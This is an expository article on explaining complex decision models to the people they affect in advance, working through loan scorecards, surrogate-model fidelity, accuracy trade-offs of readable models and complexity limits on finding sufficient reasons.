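# Explaining a Complex Model's Decisions in Advance, and Controlling Outcomes with Partial Understanding

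## What a global explanation before the decision is, and why people want one

A global ex-ante explanation is an account of a decision-making model, given to people before the model decides anything about them, that lets them work out how it will decide in every case it may face. The idea comes from the debate over explainable artificial intelligence, which grew as banks, employers, courts and hospitals began handing parts of their decisions to models that learn their rules from data. The people such a model makes or informs decisions about, such as loan applicants, job candidates and defendants at bail hearings, are its decision subjects. They rarely know how the model gets from their details to a result, and *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), a paper in moral philosophy, notes that the experts who design and deploy the system often do not know either.

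### From an application to a decision

When a woman applies for a loan, the lender turns her application form and credit record into a list of numbers, such as her monthly income and the number of payments she missed in the past two years. Each number is called a feature. The model uses these features to compute a score, which usually estimates how likely she is to repay. The lender approves the loan if the score is at or above a threshold and refuses it otherwise. In symbols, the lender approves when *f(x)* ≥ *t*, where *x* is her list of features, *f* is the model and *t* is the threshold.

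The model is "learned" because a training program builds *f* from the records of past loans, instead of a person writing it by hand. The program finds patterns that distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who did not, and turns those patterns into a rule. After that the rule generally stays fixed. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, stress that most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same output until somebody changes the model. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, use the example of a credit card application to distinguish the rule from its use on one person. The algorithm exists before anyone applies. It then runs on an applicant's data and produces a decision with consequences for her, such as a credit limit.

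Suppose training has produced a very simple rule. Every applicant starts with 40 points, gains one point for each €100 of monthly income and loses ten for each missed payment, and the lender approves anyone with 60 points or more. Our applicant earns €2,800 a month and has missed one payment, so she scores 40 + 28 − 10 = 58 and the lender turns her down. Anyone who has read the rule can do this sum for any applicant before anyone applies, so the rule is its own global explanation.

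A complex model also follows a rule, but the rule is too large for a person to trace. The model may be a deep neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees that vote on each case. People who ask for a global ex-ante explanation of such a model want what the postcard gave them. They also need to know the threshold, which is easy to forget because the lender chooses it and the model usually doesn't learn it. A lender short of funds can raise it from 60 to 65 overnight. Someone who understood the model perfectly but hadn't heard about the change could still forecast every score, but would get some of the decisions wrong.

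### Scope and timing

Explanations of automated decisions differ in scope and timing. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all the inputs it may receive, while a local explanation describes how it treats one case. A person may get either kind before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post). This gives four combinations, illustrated here with what the lender might tell the applicant.

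| | Before the decision (ex ante) | After the decision (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **Global** | "Everyone starts with 40 points, gains one per €100 of monthly income and loses ten per missed payment. We lend from 60 points." | "This is the rule we applied to everyone when you applied, and this is how we have changed it since." |
| **Local** | "If you applied today, with your present income and one missed payment, you would score 58 and we would refuse." | "You scored 58 and needed 60. Without the missed payment you would have had the loan." |

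Legal scholarship has a different grid. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) divided explanations by content and by timing to determine whether European data protection law, which obliges organisations to give some information about automated decisions, also entitles people to an explanation. An explanation of "system functionality" covers a system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences. An explanation of a "specific decision" covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. They also use credit scoring as their example. Before the decision, the provider can tell a person which types of data the system considers, that its purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set her interest rate. Afterwards, the provider can add her score, the data that counted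 in her case and the weight each item carried.

Kim and Routledge observe that computer scientists often use "global" and "local" for what this taxonomy calls "general" and "specific". The terms correspond closely but not exactly. System functionality includes facts about the institution, such as what lenders do with the score, that no description of *f* would contain. Information about functionality can also be much less complete than *f*. For example, it could be a list of the types of data a system considers, from which nobody could predict a decision.

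The word "global" is also used loosely in technical writing. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) use "global explanation" for everything from releasing source code and training data to a simple overview like the one Google publishes of its search engine. For most ordinary purposes they recommend something like a car's user manual, which describes what the system does and its limits. A manual helps a driver, but it doesn't let her calculate what the car will do on every road. A global ex-ante explanation in the full sense would have to let her do the equivalent for an AI system.

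### A local answer in advance

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation given before a decision can logically address only system functionality, because nobody can know the rationale of a specific decision until someone has made it. This leaves one of the four cells empty. Other authors include this timing in their definitions. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes global explanations as overall characterisations obtained ex ante, before the model has processed a particular sample, and local explanations as accounts of how the model worked on a particular sample, given afterwards.

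The applicant's sum shows that the pairing does not always hold, because she knew that she would score 58, and why, before the lender had decided anything. Selbst and Powles make the argument more generally. A model applies the same rule to every case, so if the model is fixed and her data are known, its logic determines the result. She has her own data, or can ask for them, so a sufficiently full explanation of the system would let her work out the result herself. They add that this would probably mean disclosing the whole model, which trade secrecy may prevent.

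Wachter and colleagues concede that when a model is simple or linear and its owner discloses it fully, the rationale of a specific decision can in principle be predicted beforehand. The dispute therefore concerns complex models, and Rubel, Castro and Pham decline to take a side in it in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a book chapter on algorithms and autonomy. Even with a complex model, the lender can run the applicant's file through it a week before she applies and tell her the result. She then knows how the model would treat her, even if neither she nor the lender knows how it treats people in general.

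Telling someone only "you would be refused" is a forecast, and it becomes an explanation when it includes a reason. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, understands transparency as access to the causes of an outcome, and points out that one can give a causal explanation in advance, as a hypothetical. For example, a candidate might hear that her unfinished degree would cause any application she made this year to fail.

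The position of Wachter and colleagues remains persuasive when something that affects the decision is not settled in advance. A loan officer may have the final say. The lender may retrain the model between the applicant's enquiry and her application, or buy data about her that she has never seen. An advance answer about her own case is then only as reliable as the assumption that nothing relevant will change.

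### Ex ante and ante-hoc

"Ex ante" refers to when a person receives an explanation. The literature on explainable AI also uses a similar-looking term, "ante-hoc," which concerns where the explanation comes from. An ante-hoc model is built to be interpretable from the start, like the points rule above; Beaudouin and colleagues call this approach explainability by design. The opposite is a post hoc method, which produces a separate explanation of a finished model that nobody can read, for example by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one.

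All the combinations occur. A lender with a fully readable scorecard may keep it private and explain it only to applicants it has already refused, in which case the model is ante-hoc and the explanation is ex post. Another lender may use a neural network, fit a small decision tree to imitate it, and print the tree in its brochure. That explanation is post hoc, but every applicant receives it ex ante. The terms are easy to confuse because "post hoc" has a second meaning. Beaudouin and colleagues note that it is also another name for local explanation, and Chung and colleagues use it that way.

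The origin of an explanation matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict decisions. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) separates "introspective" explanations, which come from the process that produced the decision, from "post-hoc rationalisation", which an outside observer could have constructed by watching the system's behaviour. It treats scope as a separate matter, since an explanation may justify one decision or teach someone how the system works more generally. A rationalisation can aim to hold for the whole model, but in general the only way to find out where it departs from the model is to keep trying inputs. The applicant with the brochure cannot tell whether the printed tree gets her case wrong.

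### What people would do with it

People want to know beforehand how a model decides, partly so that they can plan. Vaassen notes that people prepare for weighty decisions years ahead, by studying for the right degree or driving carefully, and they can do so only if they know what will count. Someone deciding whether to apply at all needs to know whether an application is worth the fee, the time and whatever mark a refusal leaves on her record. Consent also requires some idea of what the model does, because agreeing to have one's data processed means little without it. Kim and Routledge regard a general explanation given beforehand as the traditional notion of informed consent under a technical name. Public scrutiny depends on such explanations too, since citizens can hardly judge whether a system deserves a place in public life if they learn how it works only from their own refusals.

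Rubel and colleagues describe a case that shows how useful a little advance knowledge can be. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost the chance of a job with the Red Cross because an automated background check wrongly linked her to a drug charge against a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. The screening company could have told the two women apart by her address and Social Security number, which it had, but its "instant" product did not use them. At least ten other companies also held inaccurate reports on her. If Taylor knows beforehand that an employer relies on a quick search like this, she can insist on a more careful one or submit an accurate report of her own before the false one arrives. She can do this without knowing the system's formula, as long as she knows that it matches people by name and does it badly.

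The same paper extends the point to people who aren't awaiting a decision. It cites research by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record more often than searches for names associated with white people. This happened whether or not the person had an arrest record. People whose names never trigger such advertisements still have an interest, as citizens, in knowing that the system does this.

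These purposes do not all require the same knowledge. Someone planning five years ahead wants to know which features she can change and in which direction, while someone deciding whether to apply tomorrow wants a single local answer about her own case. Consent depends more on knowing what the model is used for and what its decisions lead to than on knowing its weights. Public scrutiny requires knowing how the model treats whole groups. Much of the appeal of a complete global ex-ante explanation is that it would serve all these purposes at once, but that does not mean each purpose requires a complete one.

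### Basic functionality and algorithmic control

The main alternative to the full demand starts from a more modest explanation of a model's basic functionality: what the model is for, which kinds of input it uses, and how the main ones affect the outcome. For the loan model, a lender might explain that it estimates whether people will repay, based on their income, debts and payment history, and that higher income helps an applicant while missed payments hurt.

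Much of the explanation's value comes from the last statement. Selbst and Powles harshly criticize explanations of the form "we examine features X, Y, and Z and determine an outcome", which they compare to a placebo because such a notice may make people feel that they have some control while giving them none. A bare list of features would let the applicant check her file for errors, but it would not tell her what to do next. Once she also knows the direction of each feature's effect, she has a reason to settle an overdue bill before she applies.

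Algorithmic control is the ability of decision subjects to influence a model's outcomes in line with their goals, without being able to predict all its decisions. The applicant who settles the bill exercises some of this control if doing so improves her chances, even though she cannot predict whether she will end up with 58 points or 61, or how the model will treat her neighbour. The lender still controls the rule, but she can change some of the inputs to it and thereby influence the result.

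In studies of work, "algorithmic control" often means the reverse, with managers using algorithms to control workers. For example, a ride-hailing company's software assigns trips, rates the drivers and cuts off those whose ratings fall too low.

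## What it takes to predict a model's decisions in advance

An explanation meets the full demand if an applicant can use it to forecast the model's decision in any case likely to come up, her own or her neighbour's. Put formally, there is a model *f*, an explanation *E* and a reader, who combines *E* with the details *x* of a case and arrives at a forecast, *g(E, x)*. The explanation may be at most *L* bits long, the reader must be able to compute *g* in reasonable time, and over the cases that will arise the forecasts must satisfy

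P[*g(E, x)* ≠ *f(x)*] ≤ *ε*.

In words, the chance of a wrong forecast must not exceed a chosen tolerance.

### Length, error and time

The task would be trivial without the limit on length, which is measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question. With no limit, a lender could print every number in its neural network. Sheh and Monteath accept that such a printout reflects the real decision process, but find it neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful for any but the most trivial problems. Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that people can take in only so much before further detail undermines an explanation. The limit *L* therefore depends on the reader and stays roughly the same as models grow, so explanations of larger models must compress them more.

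The tolerance *ε* is the share of wrong forecasts that people will accept, and fidelity is the remaining share, so *ε* = 0.05 means 95% fidelity. The probability covers only cases that will arise, so a wrong forecast about a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job doesn't count as an error. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, calls this share of wrong forecasts the expected error and contrasts it with the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any possible input. A bound on the worst-case error also bounds the expected error, but the reverse does not hold. Measured fidelity also depends on which cases are tested, and the same explanation can do well on one set of inputs and badly on another. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of how outsiders can reconstruct a model from its answers, measures fidelity both on 3,000 inputs sampled evenly from the whole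 input space and on a test set.

The time limit is easy to overlook. A few pages of training code and a public dataset may determine a neural network exactly, yet nobody could use them to forecast a decision by hand within the limit. Rao measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. He treats that length as a stand-in for the mental effort of understanding the function, but it does not reflect how long the program takes to run.

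### A scorecard that explains itself

Suppose a lender asks five yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least 65 points.

| Item | Points if true |
|---|---|
| Income above a set level | 20 |
| No missed payment | 30 |
| Debt below 40% of income | 25 |
| Two years in the job | 15 |
| Account at least five years old | 10 |

An applicant with a low income and a new job, but no missed payments, little debt and an old account, scores 30 + 25 + 10 = 65 and gets the loan. If her account were four years old, she would score 55 and the lender would turn her down.

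A reader can also work out the lender's decision for every type of applicant. Full marks are 100, and an applicant can lose up to 35 points and still get the loan. Anyone who fails only one item is approved, and anyone who fails three or more is rejected. Of the ten ways to fail exactly two, four lead to approval: income and job, income and account, debt and account, and job and account. None of these pairs includes a missed payment, so an applicant who has missed one must pass every other item. In total, the lender approves 10 of the 32 possible types of applicant.

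This scorecard is its own global explanation, with *ε* = 0, and takes seconds to read. Leaving aside the wording of the questions, it fits into 24 bits. All the numbers are multiples of five, so dividing by five leaves points of 4, 6, 5, 3 and 2 and a threshold of 13, and each of these six numbers fits into four bits.

### How many rules there are

The lender could have decided separately about each of the 32 types instead of using points. With two choices for every type, there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. A list of 32 yes-or-no answers can state any of them, and no notation can state every one in fewer than 32 bits. This follows from a short lemma in Rao, which says that at most 2^(*k*+1) − 1 different functions have a description of *k* bits or fewer. For *k* = 31, that is one fewer than the number of rules, so at least one rule needs 32 bits or more. For *k* = 20, it is about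 2.1 million, so explanations of 20 bits or fewer can capture at most one rule in 2,048.

Thirty yes/no inputs make about 1.07 billion types of applicant, so describing an arbitrary rule takes about that many bits, one for each type. That would fill roughly 45,000 pages, at eight bits a character and 3,000 characters a page. A thirty-item scorecard with 0 to 15 points per item takes 129 bits.

Tolerating some errors shortens the explanation only modestly. If all types are equally common and 5% of forecasts may be wrong, a single explanation serves for every rule that differs from it on at most 5% of types. For a typical arbitrary rule, this reduces the length by a fraction *H(ε)* = −*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the share of forecasts that may be wrong. For *ε* = 0.05 the fraction is 0.286, which leaves about 766 million bits.

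These figures bound only the worst case, and learned models are not arbitrary rules. A model that treated each of a billion types independently could have learned nothing from 100,000 past loans. Training works because similar people tend to get similar results, and a short explanation can use that regularity. Real cases also cluster. If 100,000 people apply, at most 100,000 of the billion types occur, and many of those are nearly identical, because people with steady jobs also tend to have higher incomes and older accounts. A model can also be simpler than its size suggests. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* shows that a large forest of decision trees can be so redundant that a single, more compact tree reproduces it exactly.

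Rao's "complexity gap theorem" establishes that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, since a shorter text that was right everywhere would itself be an exact description of the model. The theorem doesn't establish how often the errors occur among real applicants. A network stored as ten million numbers also isn't necessarily complex in this sense, because what it computes may be simple. Rao also proves that even for functions whose output changes only gradually with their inputs, the length of explanation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular learned model has a short and accurate explanation, and even where one exists, it can be computationally hard to find.

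### Models that people can read

The simplest way for a lender to provide a global explanation is to use a model that people can read in the first place. Scorecards are the smallest members of a larger family. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) places them inside the class of linear models, which belongs in turn to the class of additive models. An additive model replaces the fixed points for each item with a curve:

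score = *f₁(x₁)* + *f₂(x₂)* + … + *fₙ(xₙ)*.

The income curve might add 5 points at €1,500 a month and 20 at €3,000 or more. The reader finds her own value on each curve and adds up the points. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, which *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes as heatmaps alongside the curves. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from many small decision trees. A rule list is a chain of conditions in which the first match decides, such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments; otherwise approve anyone who earns over €3,000; otherwise refuse".

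With any of these the explanation is the model, so *ε* is zero for a reader who makes no mistakes, but the effort varies a good deal. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare sixteen such methods and label only some simulatable, including decision trees and methods that search for a single formula. They label linear models and explainable boosting machines decomposable, meaning a person can inspect each part. An applicant given thirty curves and a dozen heatmaps could in principle do the sum, but small errors in reading the charts would accumulate and, near the threshold, change the answer.

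Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training algorithms can produce additive models that are equally accurate but contradict one another. An applicant can still forecast a lender's decisions, because the lender uses one model and its curves predict that model's decisions exactly. But she can't assume that what she learned applies to another lender, or that a curve shows who actually repays. They also found that additive models using very few features can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare subpopulations. A lender can always shorten the explanation by simplifying the model, but the decisions may get worse.

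### Surrogates and their fidelity

A lender that wants to keep its neural network can fit a surrogate to it. The lender runs the network on a batch of cases, records the answers, and trains a small tree or additive model to reproduce them, ignoring who actually repaid. It then measures how often the two models agree on fresh cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, as an early example. The same survey reports a stronger result by Vidal and Schiffer from 2020, that any forest or boosted ensemble of trees can be replaced by a single decision tree that gives identical answers everywhere. Such a tree meets the requirement on *ε* but not necessarily the one on *L*, because it may be far too large to read.

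Readable surrogates usually don't agree perfectly with the model they imitate. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on half of each of four datasets, fitted surrogates on another 30% and tested the surrogates on a held-out 10%. They report how often the surrogates agreed with two networks trained to treat groups more equally. The first network predicts whether law students pass the bar exam, from a dataset of 20,427 records. An additive surrogate agreed with it in 96.6% of cases and a shallow tree in 96.9%. The second predicts deaths in intensive care, from a dataset of 21,139 records. The additive surrogate agreed with it in 96.2% of cases and the tree in 94.9%.

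These numbers look excellent until one considers how lopsided the predictions are. The ordinary network trained on the same intensive-care data predicted survival for 92% of patients. The one-line explanation "it always predicts survival" would therefore have had 92% fidelity, while missing every patient whom the network expected to die. One remedy is to discount the agreement that chance alone would produce, using a statistic called kappa:

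κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model and its surrogate each predict survival for 92% of patients, they would agree on about 85% of patients by chance (0.92² + 0.08²). If they actually agree on 95%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.66. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests whether simple rules can stand in for a new kind of network, requires a kappa of at least 0.8.

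Balagopalan and colleagues mostly use a measure that is less sensitive to lopsidedness: the chance that the surrogate ranks a case the network marks positive above one the network marks negative. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows their results for ordinary neural networks. The last column uses plain fidelity and shows how far the worst-served group, defined by sex or race, fell below the average.

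| Network predicts | Records | Variables | Ranking score, additive | Ranking score, tree | Worst group's shortfall in points (additive / tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 9 | 98.8% | 95.9% | 0.8 / 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 8 | 93.2% | 91.1% | 13.5 / 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | 49 | 90.6% | 73.4% | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 6 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.2 / 0.9 |

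The tree does worst on the task with by far the most variables, where the network can use the most combinations that a small tree has to leave out.

The last column matters to anyone who relies on an average. If a surrogate has 95% fidelity on 10,000 applicants, 500 of them recent immigrants, it makes 500 wrong forecasts. If it is right for 97% of the other 9,500 applicants, it makes 285 errors in that group and 215 among the immigrants. Fidelity for the immigrants is then 57%, not much better than a coin toss, and they could not learn this from the published figure of 95%.

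The bar exam data show a milder version of this in practice. One racial group was 13.5 points below the average, even though neither the network nor the surrogate had race as an input. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Balagopalan and colleagues gave smaller groups more weight when they trained the tree surrogates, but this did not reliably close the gaps. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) suggests that the gaps arise because a surrogate that has to cover everyone may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently, while one faithful enough to keep them often becomes too complex to read. It recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. An applicant could use these warnings, but each one takes up some of *L*.

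### Why a ranking of features predicts nothing

The most familiar global summary of a complex model is a bar chart of its most important features. People often make one with SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from each feature, which can raise or lower the score. Averaging the sizes of these contributions over many cases, ignoring their signs, gives a global ranking. For the five-item scorecard, missed payments would normally rank first, followed by debt, income, job and account.

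A second lender that approves exactly the people the first one refuses would have an identical chart, because each feature matters just as much to its decisions. A reader who has only the chart therefore cannot tell which lender it describes, even though the two disagree about all 32 types of applicant.

Knowing the direction of each effect rules out the perverse lender, but some decisions still can't be predicted. A third lender might award 23 points for no missed payment, 22 for low debt, 21 for income, 18 for the job and 16 for the account, with the same threshold of 65. The ranking and the directions are the same as on the original scorecard. But an applicant who falls short on income and job scores 61 with this lender and is refused, while on the original scorecard she scored 65 and got the loan. With a different threshold, the lenders could disagree about many more people.

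Sheh and Monteath distinguish explaining which attributes a system used from explaining how it used them, and they place importance statistics in the first category. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, thought that an adequate explanation must at least relate inputs to predictions. Their example questions are whether a model is more or less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant, and which features play the largest role. A ranking of features by importance answers only the second question. Answers to both would tell people a good deal about a lender, but far less than they need to make the forecasts that a global explanation has to support.

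A lender can use the ranking to make forecasts by fitting a small surrogate model to the top few features. *φ-Table* (2025) does this, then refits the surrogate on 50 resampled copies of the data to measure how much its coefficients vary. On a dataset of California house prices, the surrogate had moderate fidelity and the least stable coefficients of all the datasets. A brochure based on such a surrogate could give quite different weights to the same features depending on which sample its makers drew.

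### Whether readable models are less accurate

A lender would have little excuse for using a model that needs a surrogate if readable models decided as well as complex ones. Goodman and Flaxman assumed in 2016 that models able to represent richer relationships are harder to interpret. *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

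For tabular data (rows of named features, such as a loan file), the evidence long favoured sceptics of a trade-off between performance and interpretability. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand showing that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate, but only by a limited margin.

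The margin varies by dataset. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. XGBoost, a popular method for building ensembles of trees, beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree by between 0.015 and 0.19. Billa and colleagues compared readable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines and formula search generally do best when the target is a number. When the target is a yes/no class, as in lending, they found no stable ranking and could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which readable method would do best. A lender therefore has to try several before concluding that none is good enough.

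The comparison has since changed with the arrival of stronger competitors called tabular foundation models. These are large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies past records and a new case, and the network predicts the result without further training. The public leaderboard TabArena ranks such methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten comparisons for every one lost (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). When *TabArena* (2025) appeared, the best explainable boosting machine had 1,292 points and the leader had 1,569. In a later ranking of 99 entries on 51 datasets, printed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best explainable boosting machine has 1,254 points, CatBoost, another boosted ensemble of trees, has 1,400, and the leading foundation model has 1,957.

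By these Elo ratings, CatBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 70% of datasets, and the leading foundation model would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98%. But Elo counts wins regardless of their margin. On the same leaderboard, the best method's error, averaged over datasets, is 21% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 17% lower than CatBoost's. The readable model is therefore only slightly less accurate than the tree ensembles that were the usual alternative until recently, but noticeably less accurate than the newest networks.

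*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares the accuracy of explainable boosting machines with that of other models on four collections of classification tasks. Explainable boosting machines came within 0.1 percentage points of CatBoost on two collections and trailed it by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. They trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, or 14 to 51 fewer correct decisions per thousand. These tests used at most 1,600 training records per dataset, far fewer than a large bank holds, so the gap there may differ.

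Their own method comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 and makes every prediction with an explicit linear rule, but it builds a new rule for each case by correcting a shared one using past records that the foundation model treats as similar. An applicant can inspect her rule only after she applies. Before that she has only the shared part, which on ten datasets was right 76% of the time by itself and 90% with the corrections. The method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) has the same limitation. It turns each prediction into a weighted average of past outcomes and stays within 0.2% of the original model's accuracy on 55 datasets, but forecasting a decision would require the past records and the network that sets the weights. Both methods are interpretable in that people can check a prediction once they have it. Of the models in these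 comparisons, only the older scorecards, trees and additive models let people forecast decisions.

Images and text are harder because their individual inputs, such as the pixels in an X-ray, mean too little on their own to be given points. Designers can get around this with a concept bottleneck, in which a network first converts the image into a list of named concepts and a simpler rule then decides from that list. *Chat-CBM* (2025) acknowledges that an incomplete list restricts what the model can represent. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) had good results with a network that classifies breast masses by comparing parts of a mammogram with learned examples, and its explanations fitted a radiologist's viewpoint. In other experiments on medical images, though, interpretability fell as accuracy rose. In both designs a person can follow the last step, but to predict the decision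 for a new image, they must also know which concepts or examples the network will detect in it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious attempt for text, Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that routes its predictions through a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and in the paper's experiments the performance penalty for interpretability did not grow with scale. A user can trace which concepts, input words and training documents contributed to a passage, but only after the model has written it. A complex network still determines which concepts become active, so even a reader who had memorised the whole library could not work out how the model would answer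 a new question.

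## Why short and accurate descriptions are hard to find

A lender that keeps its complex model can get a global explanation by computing one from the model, or by explaining many single decisions and hoping that a general picture emerges. Since 2020, researchers have proved limits on both methods. Each proof covers a particular class of models and kind of explanation, and the results vary a good deal with both.

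### Sufficient reasons

Suppose the lender with the five-item scorecard refuses an applicant who has missed a payment and whose account is less than five years old. The applicant loses 40 of the 100 points for those two facts, so she cannot reach 65 whatever her income, debt and job. The two facts form a sufficient reason for the refusal, which is a set of features whose values fix the output however the other features vary. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal whose software rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content.

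An applicant's entire file is always a sufficient reason, so only short sufficient reasons are useful. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find the shortest one when all inputs are yes/no. It is easy to find for a scorecard or any other linear model. The lender ranks the items by how strongly they support the decision in the applicant's case, then adds them in that order until the remaining items can no longer change the result.

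Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's decision is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, even though anyone can follow a tree by hand. The conditions along an applicant's path through the tree form a sufficient reason, but a much shorter one may exist if other branches lead to the same decision, and finding it can mean searching through a huge number of combinations. The problem is harder still for neural networks, because even checking a proposed reason means ruling out exceptions among all the ways of filling in the remaining features, and finding the shortest reason requires a search in addition to these checks.

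The proofs translate problems known to be hard into questions about a model. A common building block of neural networks computes max(0, *s*), where *s* is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If yes/no inputs are coded as 1 and 0, max(0, 1 − *x*) computes "not *x*" and max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* − 1) computes "*x₁* and *x₂*". A network can therefore compute any logical formula, so questions about networks are at least as hard as the same questions about formulas.

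All this concerns one decision at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient for every possible applicant. The paper proves that each model has exactly one minimal such set, which consists of every feature that can by itself change some applicant's decision. For the scorecard, the set contains all five items, since even the ten points for an old account can raise a score from 55 to 65. Whether this set is harder to find than a local reason depends on the model.

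| Model | Shortest reason for one decision | Shortest reason for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Decision tree | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy |
| Neural network | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

For trees and networks, the global problem is easier than explaining a single decision because it has only one answer. A program can find that answer by testing the features one by one, in any order, and dropping each one that never matters. But a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, so a program that drops features one by one may end with a long reason.

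The opposite is true of linear models. An item worth one point matters only if some combination of the other items adds up to exactly one point below the threshold. Finding such a combination is a classic hard problem, but only when the point values have many digits. When they range from 0 to 15, a computer can quickly list every total the other items can reach.

### When the whole model is easier than one case

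A reason that must hold without exception is often too long to be useful. The probabilistic version requires only that people who share the applicant's values on a set *S* usually get her decision:

P[*f(z)* = *f(x)*, given that *z* matches *x* on *S*] ≥ *δ*.

Here *x* is the applicant, *z* is a randomly drawn person who matches her on *S*, and *δ* is the required probability. The global version averages over all applicants, so it measures how often two people who match on *S* get the same decision.

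In the scorecard example, suppose all 32 types of applicant are equally common and *S* contains missed payments and debt. The types then fall into four groups of eight.

| Missed a payment? | Debt below 40% of income? | Types approved, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 7 |
| No | No | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 |

Two people drawn at random from the top group get the same decision with probability (7/8)² + (1/8)², or 78%. The average over all four groups is 80%, so two matching people get different decisions 20% of the time.

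The table is also a short global explanation. A reader who always forecasts the more common decision in a group is right for 28 of the 32 types, a fidelity of 87.5%. In general, if matching people get different decisions at a rate *r*, the best such table is wrong at a rate between *r*/2 and *r*. This is because, in a group where a share *q* gets the more common decision, the table is wrong at a rate of 1 − *q* and matching pairs get different decisions at a rate of 2*q*(1 − *q*), with *q* between ½ and 1. Results about probabilistic sufficient reasons therefore also apply to forecasting.

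Adding a feature to a description can make it a worse guide to one applicant's decision, but in the global problem, which averages over everyone, an extra feature never lowers agreement. One approved applicant has no missed payments, high debt, a good income, a steady job and a new account. Among people who share her clean payment record, 56% are approved. Among those who also share her high debt, only 25% are, so adding debt makes the set of features a worse guide to her decision. Averaged over everyone, agreement rises from 70% with missed payments alone to 80% with debt as well.

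*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) builds on this difference. Its procedure starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers agreement least, stopping when any further deletion would bring agreement below *δ*. For any model that is quick to run, this efficiently finds a global set from which nothing more can be removed, provided the average is over a fixed dataset. For a single decision by a neural network or tree ensemble, no efficient algorithm can achieve even this unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

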